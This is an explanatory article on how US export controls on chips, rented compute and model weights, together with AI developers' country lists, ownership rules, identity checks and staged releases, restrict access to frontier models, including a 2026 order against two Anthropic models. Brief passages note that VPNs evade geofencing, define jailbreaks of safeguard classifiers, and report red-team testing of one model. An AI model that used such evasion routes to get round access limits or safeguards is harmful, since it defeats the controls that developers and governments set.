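# How export controls and developers' own safety limits together restrict access to the most capable AI models

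## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

Two kinds of limit decide who can use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments, above all that of the United States, control exports of the chips and computing power the models depend on, and sometimes of the models themselves. The companies that develop the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, refuse service to certain countries, owners and users, and may withhold a new model from the public. Companies choose these limits themselves and write them into their contracts and software, whereas export controls have the force of law. The two usually operate in parallel, but they interacted directly in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models and the company disabled both for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported.

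### How people reach a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To make one, a developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called model weights, on enormous quantities of text, computer code and images. At each step, the training software compares the network's predictions with the real data and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Further training then teaches the network to follow instructions, use tools and decline certain requests. The processing power needed to train and run a model is usually called "compute".

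The finished weights are a file. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model, alter it, or train away its refusals. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download. Developers of closed-weight models keep it on their own or a partner's servers and sell hosted access. The user's request travels over the internet to a data centre, the model computes an answer there, and only the answer is sent back. People use hosted access through an app or a website, and other companies' software uses it through an application programming interface (API). Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models typically stay on servers in the United States, so users abroad can use the capability but do not possess the technology. A rival who collects enough of the answers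 can still train another model on them, which is called distillation.

### Four things to withhold

Restricting access can mean withholding chips, rented compute, model weights or hosted access.

Chips are the most tangible of these. A company that buys them can train its own models or run someone else's, and the seller then has little say in how they are used. US export rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can carry out each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

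A customer can train a model by renting compute, which means using chips in another company's data centre without ever receiving the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use (civilian and military) goods, had earlier advised that such a service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that advice with a new rule on remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

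A developer can easily withhold a model's weights by not publishing them, but once they are published, nobody can recall the copies. In January 2025 BIS also tried to control closed weights by law. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the worldwide licence requirement it introduced for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

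Hosted access is the easiest of the four to adjust. The provider can grant, meter or end it for each account, and can refuse individual requests. A company that rents out compute can likewise cut off a customer. Suppliers can do little about chips or weights they have already handed over. Limits on chips and compute mostly affect people who want to build models, while limits on weights and hosted access mostly affect people who want to use them.

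### How an export control works

BIS writes and applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An export control usually requires an exporter to obtain a licence, meaning permission from BIS, before a particular transaction; it is seldom a flat ban. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

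The exporter begins by classifying the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, software and technology, and anything subject to the regulations but not on the list falls into a catch-all class, EAR99. The regulations cover nearly every item in the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published software, so a model that anyone may download is generally not covered. An item that is subject to the regulations does not necessarily need a licence. For a listed item, the exporter looks up the destination on a table called the Commerce Country Chart. An "X" in the relevant cell means the shipment needs a licence, unless one of several standing exceptions applies.

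The end user and the end use can trigger export controls even when the item and the destination do not. An office chair is on no control list, but an exporter may not sell one to a buyer who has lost export privileges under a denial order. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that advanced AI chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even when the buyer is in Singapore or Malaysia. The same applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2025) also warned that supplying chips to train AI models may require authorisation, because the training could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in those countries. The question about what else the recipient does covers conduct such as financing or shipping goods for a weapons project.

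Export controls still apply after an item has been exported. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and giving it a new user or a new use within the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either can need its own licence.

An export can take place inside the United States. If an American engineer shows a foreign colleague controlled technology or source code, or explains it in conversation, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country of citizenship or permanent residence. A company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to that country, and holders of a US green card are exempt, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). If the colleague has ties to two foreign countries, the status acquired last generally determines which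 one counts, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen would therefore normally count as Canadian. Whether a foreigner who only types questions into a hosted model receives "technology" in this sense is disputed.

Most licence requirements appear in published rules, but BIS can also impose one on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The letter requires a licence for named items or customers, and may cover items that no rule previously covered. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its October rule on chip exports to China. The letters appeal to the agency because they are fast. The same report quotes a lawyer, Fischer, who objected that the items in these letters do not appear on the public control list and that exporters are not treated equally.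 A competitor that has not received a letter may still be free to sell the same items.

BIS issues licences, while another part of the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn NIST's US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). The centre, which has no licensing power, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists these duties under that newer name, though most documents from 2026 use the old abbreviation. Hoefer (2026) observed in June, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, that the government could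 assess models but had no published standard for which findings should lead to which restrictions.

### How a developer's own limits work

A developer's limits depend on much the same questions: which model is being used, where, by whom and for what purpose. The basic tool for setting these limits is the terms of service, the contract that every customer accepts. It can list the countries where the developer offers its models, exclude companies with certain owners, and forbid uses such as building weapons or training a competing model.

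Software then enforces part of the contract. With geofencing, the provider refuses service based on where a user appears to be, which it infers mainly from the user's internet address. Users can get around this with a virtual private network, which routes their connection through another country. Geofencing also checks only apparent location, so a foreigner travelling in a permitted country can get access without disguising where they are. To learn who owns a corporate customer or what passport a user holds, the developer has to ask for documents.

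Developers limit how a model is used by training it to decline some requests and by adding safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. For Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, Anthropic combined several safeguards with monitoring and a requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. Testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours attacking the model without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on every kind of blocked request. Anthropic conceded that no provider can yet rule out narrower jailbreaks.

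Developers can also use a staged release, giving a model first to a few users, or in limited amounts, and widening access later. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it did not intend to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and limited it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative. In June it sold Fable 5 widely but reserved Mythos 5 for chosen cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. The June arrangement is a trusted-access programme, in which vetted users get a stronger or less restricted model than the public does.

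Developers make these decisions under published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In broad terms, the developer names dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. It commits to strengthening safeguards or holding the model back if the results cross a threshold. The developer sets the thresholds and usually judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

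Public and voluntary limits differ most in how they are enforced and what recourse people have. BIS can fine a company that breaks an export rule, and prosecutors can seek prison terms. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, or sue over the contract, but it can also rewrite those terms within a month. An exporter can apply to an agency for a licence, while a user whom a developer turns away often has nobody to apply to. In practice the two kinds of limits overlap, because a government that restricts hosted access depends on the developer to carry it out. Reddie describes private firms becoming "de facto gatekeepers" for strategically important technology, with commercial interests that may not match the public's.

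Export controls and a developer's own limits can exclude different people. For example, a Canadian programmer at a software company in Seattle has a work visa but no green card. The employer pays for Claude, Anthropic serves both Canada and the United States, and the work consists of fixing payroll software. The programmer met all of Anthropic's own requirements for Fable 5, but the order of 12 June 2026 covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Under an ordinary deemed-export rule, the programmer's access would have depended on whether an export to Canada needed a licence, but this order applied regardless. An American colleague was not covered by the order but still could not use Mythos 5, because Anthropic had limited it to selected users and their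 company was not among them.

### The dispute over restriction

People disagree about what such limits achieve. Supporters argue that they keep dangerous abilities from hostile states and criminals, or at least delay them, giving defenders time to prepare. A capability that has spread cannot be brought back, so a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late. Critics reply that restriction moves users and development beyond the restricting party's reach, to foreign developers, open-weight models and data centres abroad. They can cite chip controls as an example. As BIS tightened sales to China, demand rose in nearby countries, where data centres could rent computing power to Chinese companies that were unable to buy the hardware, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Supporters can instead conclude from the same episode that the control had a gap.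 BIS (2026) said the purpose of its November rule was to close that gap.

Part of the disagreement is over what to compare a model against. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is reason enough to restrict a model, whatever else is on the market. The incremental approach spares companies and allies pointless controls, but officials can apply it only if they know what comparable models around the world can do. The capability-based approach is much easier to administer, but it would restrict almost every frontier model.

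## What do export controls cover: chips, computing or models?

As of December 2026, US export rules cover advanced chips and, since 19 November, much of the computing power that data centres abroad rent to Chinese companies. No published rule lists AI models as such. BIS wrote one in January 2025 but never enforced it and has now repealed it, though the agency can still restrict a particular model by letter. Several of these rules were meant to close gaps left by earlier ones.

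### The chip rules

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters now needed a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, or certain machines for making them. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains the reasons for these earlier rules. The agency expected foreign military and intelligence services to use AI for planning, electronic warfare and surveillance, and judged that even a small number of chips would help them.

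In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to more countries and introduced the worldwide test of where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The embargoed countries in that test are the 22 members of Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran. Here, a "D:5 company" means one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of those countries or in Macau.

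The rules define an advanced chip by its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density test covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. Nvidia's H100, long a standard chip for training AI models, can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

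Nvidia made a weaker AI chip, the H20, with a TPP below 4,800 for the Chinese market. On 9 April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence for the chip anyway. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its filing to investors was the only public record of the letter, according to National Law Review. The government reversed its position in July, again without publishing anything, and sales resumed.

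BIS published its next change, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on 15 January. It ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and BIS now considers those applications case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and qualifies. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is too high to qualify.

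The H200 still needs a licence, and to get one the exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from them. An independent tester in the United States must also verify the chip's performance, according to the Federal Register notice (2026). Cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer any model weights trained on them, as National Law Review reported. BIS can therefore use a chip licence to restrict a model, even where no rule on models exists.

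### The AI Diffusion Rule

The H20 and H200 decisions concerned sales to China. A year before the H200 rule, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS had tried much broader controls with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the strongest closed models, to any country. The controls already in place dealt with small shipments to adversaries, but they did little about large shipments to other countries and did not list finished models.

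A new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, controlled model weights. It covered a model's "parameters", meaning any value learned in training, if the developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations to train the model. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

BIS focused on weights because they are the hardest part of a model for an adversary to reproduce. Descriptions of how a model is built are often public, but weights are expensive to train and, once stolen, easy to copy. BIS considered the risk from even one leak to be extreme.

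The choice of 10²⁶ operations is easier to criticise. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability, citing evidence that more compute generally produces a better model for a given model design. Developers also set a compute budget before training starts, so they would know in advance whether the rule applied. But BIS observed that the leading companies had found ways to get more capability from the same compute. As those methods spread, a fixed number of operations becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

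Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open publication to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks "for now". A developer could also train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations and in some cases more, without making the resulting model subject to export controls.

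A related exemption freed any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model from the control, however much compute was used to train it, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. This could have narrowed 4E091 considerably as open models improved. In July 2026, according to National Law Review, the government's testers at CAISI judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. On that assessment, the control would have applied only to closed models released in roughly the previous six months.

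The rule also did not restrict access to hosted models. BIS reasoned that controlling the location of the weights and the large clusters of chips would let people around the world keep using the models through apps and APIs. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, includes a similar assurance that approved data centres could offer API access and rent out chips for running models, unless the government imposed equivalent limits on computing inside the United States.

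What an exporter could send depended on where the recipient had its headquarters as well as where it was:

| Recipient's base | Advanced chips | Closed weights covered by 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Generally no licence, if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules | No licence, if the recipient met security requirements |
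| Macau and the D:5 countries | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |
| Everywhere else, including India, Israel, Brazil and Switzerland | No licence for small orders; larger ones counted against a national allocation | Licence, normally refused |

For the countries in the last row, a small order meant up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Above that limit, BIS expected to approve licences until a country had received 790 million TPP, some 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse them. A government could double its allocation by giving the US government suitable security assurances.

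Data-centre companies could obtain much more by passing a security review. Chips sent to an approved company did not count towards the national allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies approved for a single country could build up to about 5 billion TPP there by 2027, equivalent to roughly 320,000 H100s. This allowance in effect let most of the world build large AI data centres, but BIS set it about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

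### Weights trained abroad on US chips

The Diffusion Rule also covered models that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad if certain US technology was used to make them. BIS already had one for chips. The Diffusion Rule treated model weights as a product of the foreign data centre where they were trained. If the data centre's chips were subject to the listed US controls, so were closed weights trained on them, provided the training passed the threshold.

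Suppose an Indian company had trained a closed model of this size in Mumbai on Nvidia chips. It would have needed a US licence to copy the weights to its own subsidiary in Dubai, and BIS would normally have refused. A British company could have sent similar weights to its Dubai subsidiary without a licence, as long as the facility there met the security requirements. Yet either company could have published its weights for anyone to download, because the control did not cover published weights.

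BIS had two reasons for exempting published models, although the result looks odd. Publication benefits the public in ways that a private transfer does not, and the agency did not think the best open models were yet as dangerous as the best closed ones. The exemption would have been harder to defend if a developer had published a frontier model, and BIS said it would keep watching for that risk.

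The rule restricted foreign employees less than foreign companies. Regular permanent staff could work with controlled weights without a deemed-export licence if their employer was headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favoured places. A Brazilian engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer would have needed no licence, but a Brazilian company's application for the same weights would have faced a presumption of refusal.

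### Non-enforcement and repeal

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month, after industry and US allies protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. But BIS did not amend the regulations, so 4E091 stayed in the official text for another year and a half.

According to National Law Review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the regulation was itself a rule, and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The finding did not bring the control on model weights into effect. But as long as the regulation's text remained in place, officials could in principle have begun enforcing it with little warning.

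BIS removed 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists both among the deletions, along with the low-volume exception and the approval scheme for data centres. Articles written before that date, including National Law Review's from July, describe 4E091 as still in the regulations, which was correct at the time. BIS kept one significant part of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for chips. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with US technology therefore remains subject to US export law after someone builds it into a server in another country (National Law Review, 2026).

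### Rented compute: the November 2026 rule

The same document that repealed the Diffusion Rule introduced new controls on remote access, to close the gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009 that such renting was not an export and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When BIS announced the new rule, it credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

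The central provision, section 744.24, applies to chips and servers bound for a data centre in any foreign country. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to D:5 companies.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed it. With the more powerful B200, 334 are enough, by National Law Review's calculation. A frontier developer uses many times more. Even running nonstop at full eight-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the Diffusion Rule began to control weights. The new rule therefore affects ordinary commercial customers as well as companies trying to train a frontier model.

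Suppose a data centre in Osaka rents 400 H100s to a Chinese games company and another 400 to a Singaporean retailer whose parent is in Shanghai. Together the two customers have access to about 12.7 million TPP, which puts the data centre over the limit. Its supplier then needs a licence to send it additional advanced chips, apparently even if those chips are for Japanese customers. Moving the retailer to a second site would not help if the operator ran both sites as a single pool, because BIS adds up the computing power across such "linked data centres", including those joined only by digital networks.

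BIS expects the supplier to obtain evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks may also have to cover the customers' own clients because, according to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts computing power used by a company from elsewhere that is training models for a D:5 company or providing models to one.

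The rule can also cover chips already in place. If an operator starts using them to serve D:5 companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission. Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not define "significant", though it seems to mean the 12 million threshold, and does not say which prohibition the licence would lift.

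An exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. It applies only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer could use the computing power to choose which shoes to show a shopper, but not to run a chatbot that writes descriptions of the shoes, because the definition of a recommender system excludes systems that generate content.

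BIS also reinterpreted an older provision, which since 2023 has required a licence to export chips "for" a D:5 company. BIS says this has always covered chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. A facility with 400 H100s that rents 250 of them to one Chinese customer meets this test, even though it is well below 12 million TPP. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. This is awkward for businesses that relied on its earlier opinions. As recently as 31 May, BIS (2026) issued guidance that did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. Whether BIS has any authority over remote access is disputed.

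National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, whatever the intended use. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the supplier must then report its shipments each month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, though both need a licence if they cross the threshold for serving D:5 companies. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only companies BIS has already approved.

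Chinese companies could also get advanced chips by designing their own and having a foreign factory make them. BIS narrowed this route too, by making it harder for factories to treat such chips as uncontrolled. The change also affects designers in some friendly countries. Those headquartered in Israel, for instance, can no longer qualify automatically as "authorized" and need individual approval, according to Holland & Knight.

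### Controls in other countries

Other governments restrict parts of the same technology. In August 2020 China's commerce and science ministries added algorithms for personalised recommendations to their catalogue of technologies that need permission for export. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began to require licences to export certain advanced chipmaking machines. None of these controls covers the weights of frontier models. The United States also considers other countries' controls when it sets its own. The Diffusion Rule favoured the 18 allies and partners partly because their governments had measures to prevent diversion, and BIS now considers the strength of a country's export controls when it reviews licences for the five newly listed destinations.

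### What remains for models

With 4E091 gone, an American developer no longer faces a listed control on storing closed weights abroad. It must consider who will receive the weights and how they will be used, because the general rules on military, weapons and sanctioned users still apply. The conditions on H200 licences can also restrict weights trained on those chips. The November rule can affect a developer indirectly if it runs its models in a foreign data centre and serves D:5 companies from there.

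BIS can also act by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The letter imposed a licence requirement and reportedly relied on ECRA and the rules on military-intelligence uses, according to National Law Review. It was in some respects stricter than the Diffusion Rule, the published control that BIS was declining to enforce. The rule favoured 18 allies and partners, exempted most foreign employees of American companies, and did not restrict access through apps and APIs. The letter initially made no exception for allies or employees, and the access it restricted was mostly through apps and APIs.

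## How do developers keep users in some places out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude people mainly by location, and Anthropic also excludes companies based on who owns them. Their routine checks do not establish a user's nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that this is why Anthropic responded to the June 2026 order by shutting off two models for everyone.

### Lists of supported countries

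OpenAI and Google each publish a list of the places they serve and exclude the rest. OpenAI does not publish a list of unsupported countries, so excluded users can see that their country is missing but not why. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Afghanistan, but Google's list for the Gemini API does not. Both omit China, Belarus and Cuba.

A company may block one of its products in a place but offer another there. Google's list of places where the Gemini API is available leaves out Hong Kong, but in March 2026 the company announced that it would open the Gemini web app to all users there, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). Google also suggests that developers outside the listed countries try the Gemini API through its cloud platform, Vertex AI. A report that Gemini is "unavailable" somewhere may therefore be true of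 only one product.

The lists are binding on customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers and their users to follow the company's regional policy. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that any of those users is breaking the policy. Individual consumers must follow the same policy.

OpenAI likewise forbids "offering access" from unsupported countries, which makes its customers responsible for where their own products are used. China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already missing from the supported list when OpenAI began to enforce this rule more strictly in 2024. *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a warning email that OpenAI sent to one customer before the new blocks began on 9 July. The customer tried to comply by blocking traffic from unsupported regions, but had several API keys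 for different projects and could not tell which was responsible. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said that the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. Regional rules therefore depend heavily on customers, who may know less than the model's developer about where requests come from.

### What each check can establish

Developers usually check the network connection first. A person who tries to sign up with OpenAI or create an API key from an unsupported place gets an error message, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*. Such geofencing does not always check the user's own connection. On Colab, Google's service for running code on remote machines, the regional limit depends on the location of the machine, not the user, according to a June 2026 copy of Google's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

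Network checks can also block legitimate customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that people with accounts from a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling elsewhere. Some still see an error after they return home, and OpenAI advises them to clear their browser's stored data or try another browser.

Anthropic also requires new users to enter a phone number from a supported location and type in a six-digit code that the company texts to it, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. A correct code shows that the person could read messages sent to that number when the account was opened, but not who they are or where they will use the account later.

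Developers can also use payment details to judge where a user is. OpenAI blocks users who pay with a method from outside its supported countries. In 2025 Anthropic told customers whose cards had been declined to make sure the billing address matched the card's country of origin and was in a supported location. Payment details can link an account to a bank and an address, but people who use a free service don't provide any, and the details on a company account may identify only the employer.

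These checks are more informative together, because a false result on one may conflict with the others. But they all concern a person's ties to a place. A Chinese student living in Manchester with a British phone number and bank card can pass every check for Claude. A British engineer living in Shanghai would not qualify, even with a British passport, phone and card, because Anthropic offers Claude.ai only to customers "physically located" in supported regions.

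Developers can learn more from an identity document. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for government-issued ID to make sure users are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions. Anthropic asks some users for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, sometimes with a live selfie. These checks can establish who somebody is, but not always their citizenship.

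### Exclusion by ownership

Until 4 September 2025, Anthropic's regional rules did not bar companies that had an office in a supported country but owners in an unsupported one. On that date, Anthropic barred any organisation whose ownership makes it subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

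Under Anthropic's 50% ownership test, a software company in Singapore can no longer use Claude if a parent in Shenzhen owns 60% of its shares, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. If the parent owned only 40%, the test would not exclude the company, but Anthropic could still exclude it by deciding that the parent controlled it. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic measures indirect ownership through a chain of part-owned companies, or what counts as control below 50%.

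The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* describes the ban as the first time a major US AI company had restricted customers based on majority ownership. This is more accurate than Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), which called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, because OpenAI had already excluded the country. The ownership test resembles BIS's headquarters test for advanced chips, but Anthropic adopted it by changing a contract.

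The main differences between the three companies' policies are these:

| Developer | Places served | Rule on owners | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Countries on its published list | None in its country policy | Payment method; government ID in some cases |
| Anthropic | Countries on its published list | Excludes organisations controlled from unsupported regions, including those more than 50% owned by companies there | Phone number and billing address; government ID or business registration in some cases |
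| Google | A separate list for each product; the API list omits mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia | None in its API regional policy | Minimum age of 18 for AI Studio, its tool for developers |

### Models sold through cloud companies

Many businesses buy access to a model from a cloud company instead of the model's developer. The cloud company handles the account, billing and customer checks, so the developer may know little about who is using its model. Developers use contracts to apply their regional rules to these customers. Under terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) allowed customers and their users to use the service only in countries that Anthropic itself supported. A customer in a country that Google's cloud served but Anthropic did not could therefore have bought other cloud services, but not Claude.

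The contract sets out who may use the model, but someone still has to enforce it at each step. When Anthropic suspended its two models in June, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the models through a managed service or another platform. The law firm was concerned about software that selects a model automatically, because employees may not know which model they are using.

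### Why developers exclude places

Developers have the least choice where sanctions and export law apply. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from giving access to anyone under US sanctions, or to any country where the export would need a licence the customer does not have. Anthropic must normally give 30 days' notice to end a contract for its own convenience, but it can end one immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service.

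National security concerns can lead a company to restrict access more than the law requires. Anthropic justified its ownership rule by arguing that companies under Chinese control can be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff want. It worried that these companies' products could end up serving a foreign military.

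Anthropic had a competitive motive too. In the same announcement, it warned that excluded companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation and then compete with American and allied companies. Its commercial terms forbid all customers, whatever their country, from using the service to train a competing model. The ownership rule therefore protects Anthropic's business as well as national security, but it also costs the company revenue. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive discussed the rule's effect on revenue with the Financial Times. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

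Local regulation can delay a product even in friendly countries, so a country's absence from a company's list of supported countries is poor evidence that the company considers it dangerous. Google has said it will bring some AI features to more places in a way "consistent with local regulations" and its own AI principles. Its Bard chatbot, later renamed Gemini, opened in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not reach the European Union until July. Google had postponed a June launch there after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received a detailed briefing or an assessment of the privacy risks. Canada also had to wait. Anthropic left it out when extending Claude.ai to 95 countries that year, and Bard was not available there either, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*.

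Compliance delays are usually easier to end than security exclusions. A developer can supply a missing privacy assessment or change how it handles data, but a company in Shenzhen can do little about the Chinese laws that Anthropic objects to.

### How well exclusion holds

Regional limits make access harder but do not stop it completely. Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2025 announcement that companies from restricted regions "continue accessing our services in various ways", including through foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI's 2024 warning email is also evidence that people used its services from places it did not support. Neither source shows how much use remained after the companies tightened their rules, or therefore how well the changes worked.

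Stricter enforcement can reduce use from excluded places but tends to block more legitimate customers. OpenAI's advice to returning travellers shows that even a simple location check makes mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, and told users to appeal if they thought a ban was wrong. A developer that sets the rule itself can tolerate wrongly blocking some users and wrongly admitting others. Under an export order, it has less room for error because each prohibited user it admits may be a violation of the law.

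### Identity documents and nationality

Anthropic began limited identity checks on Claude in April 2026, using a company called Persona. On 8 June it published a new privacy policy, effective 8 July, with a clause on "Verification Data". According to ConductAtlas, which compared the old and new texts, the clause covers an image of a government-issued document "and the information appearing on it", such as the ID number and date of birth. Depending on the verification method, Anthropic may also collect a photo or video of the user and a template of their facial geometry.

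HSF Kramer interprets the change as allowing Anthropic to collect data on citizenship and nationality. The clause does not mention citizenship, but the reading is reasonable when the document is a passport, which states the holder's nationality. The firm also presumes that Anthropic made the change to comply with the export order of 12 June, which is unlikely because Anthropic published the policy four days earlier. An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, said the update was unrelated to the two models, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

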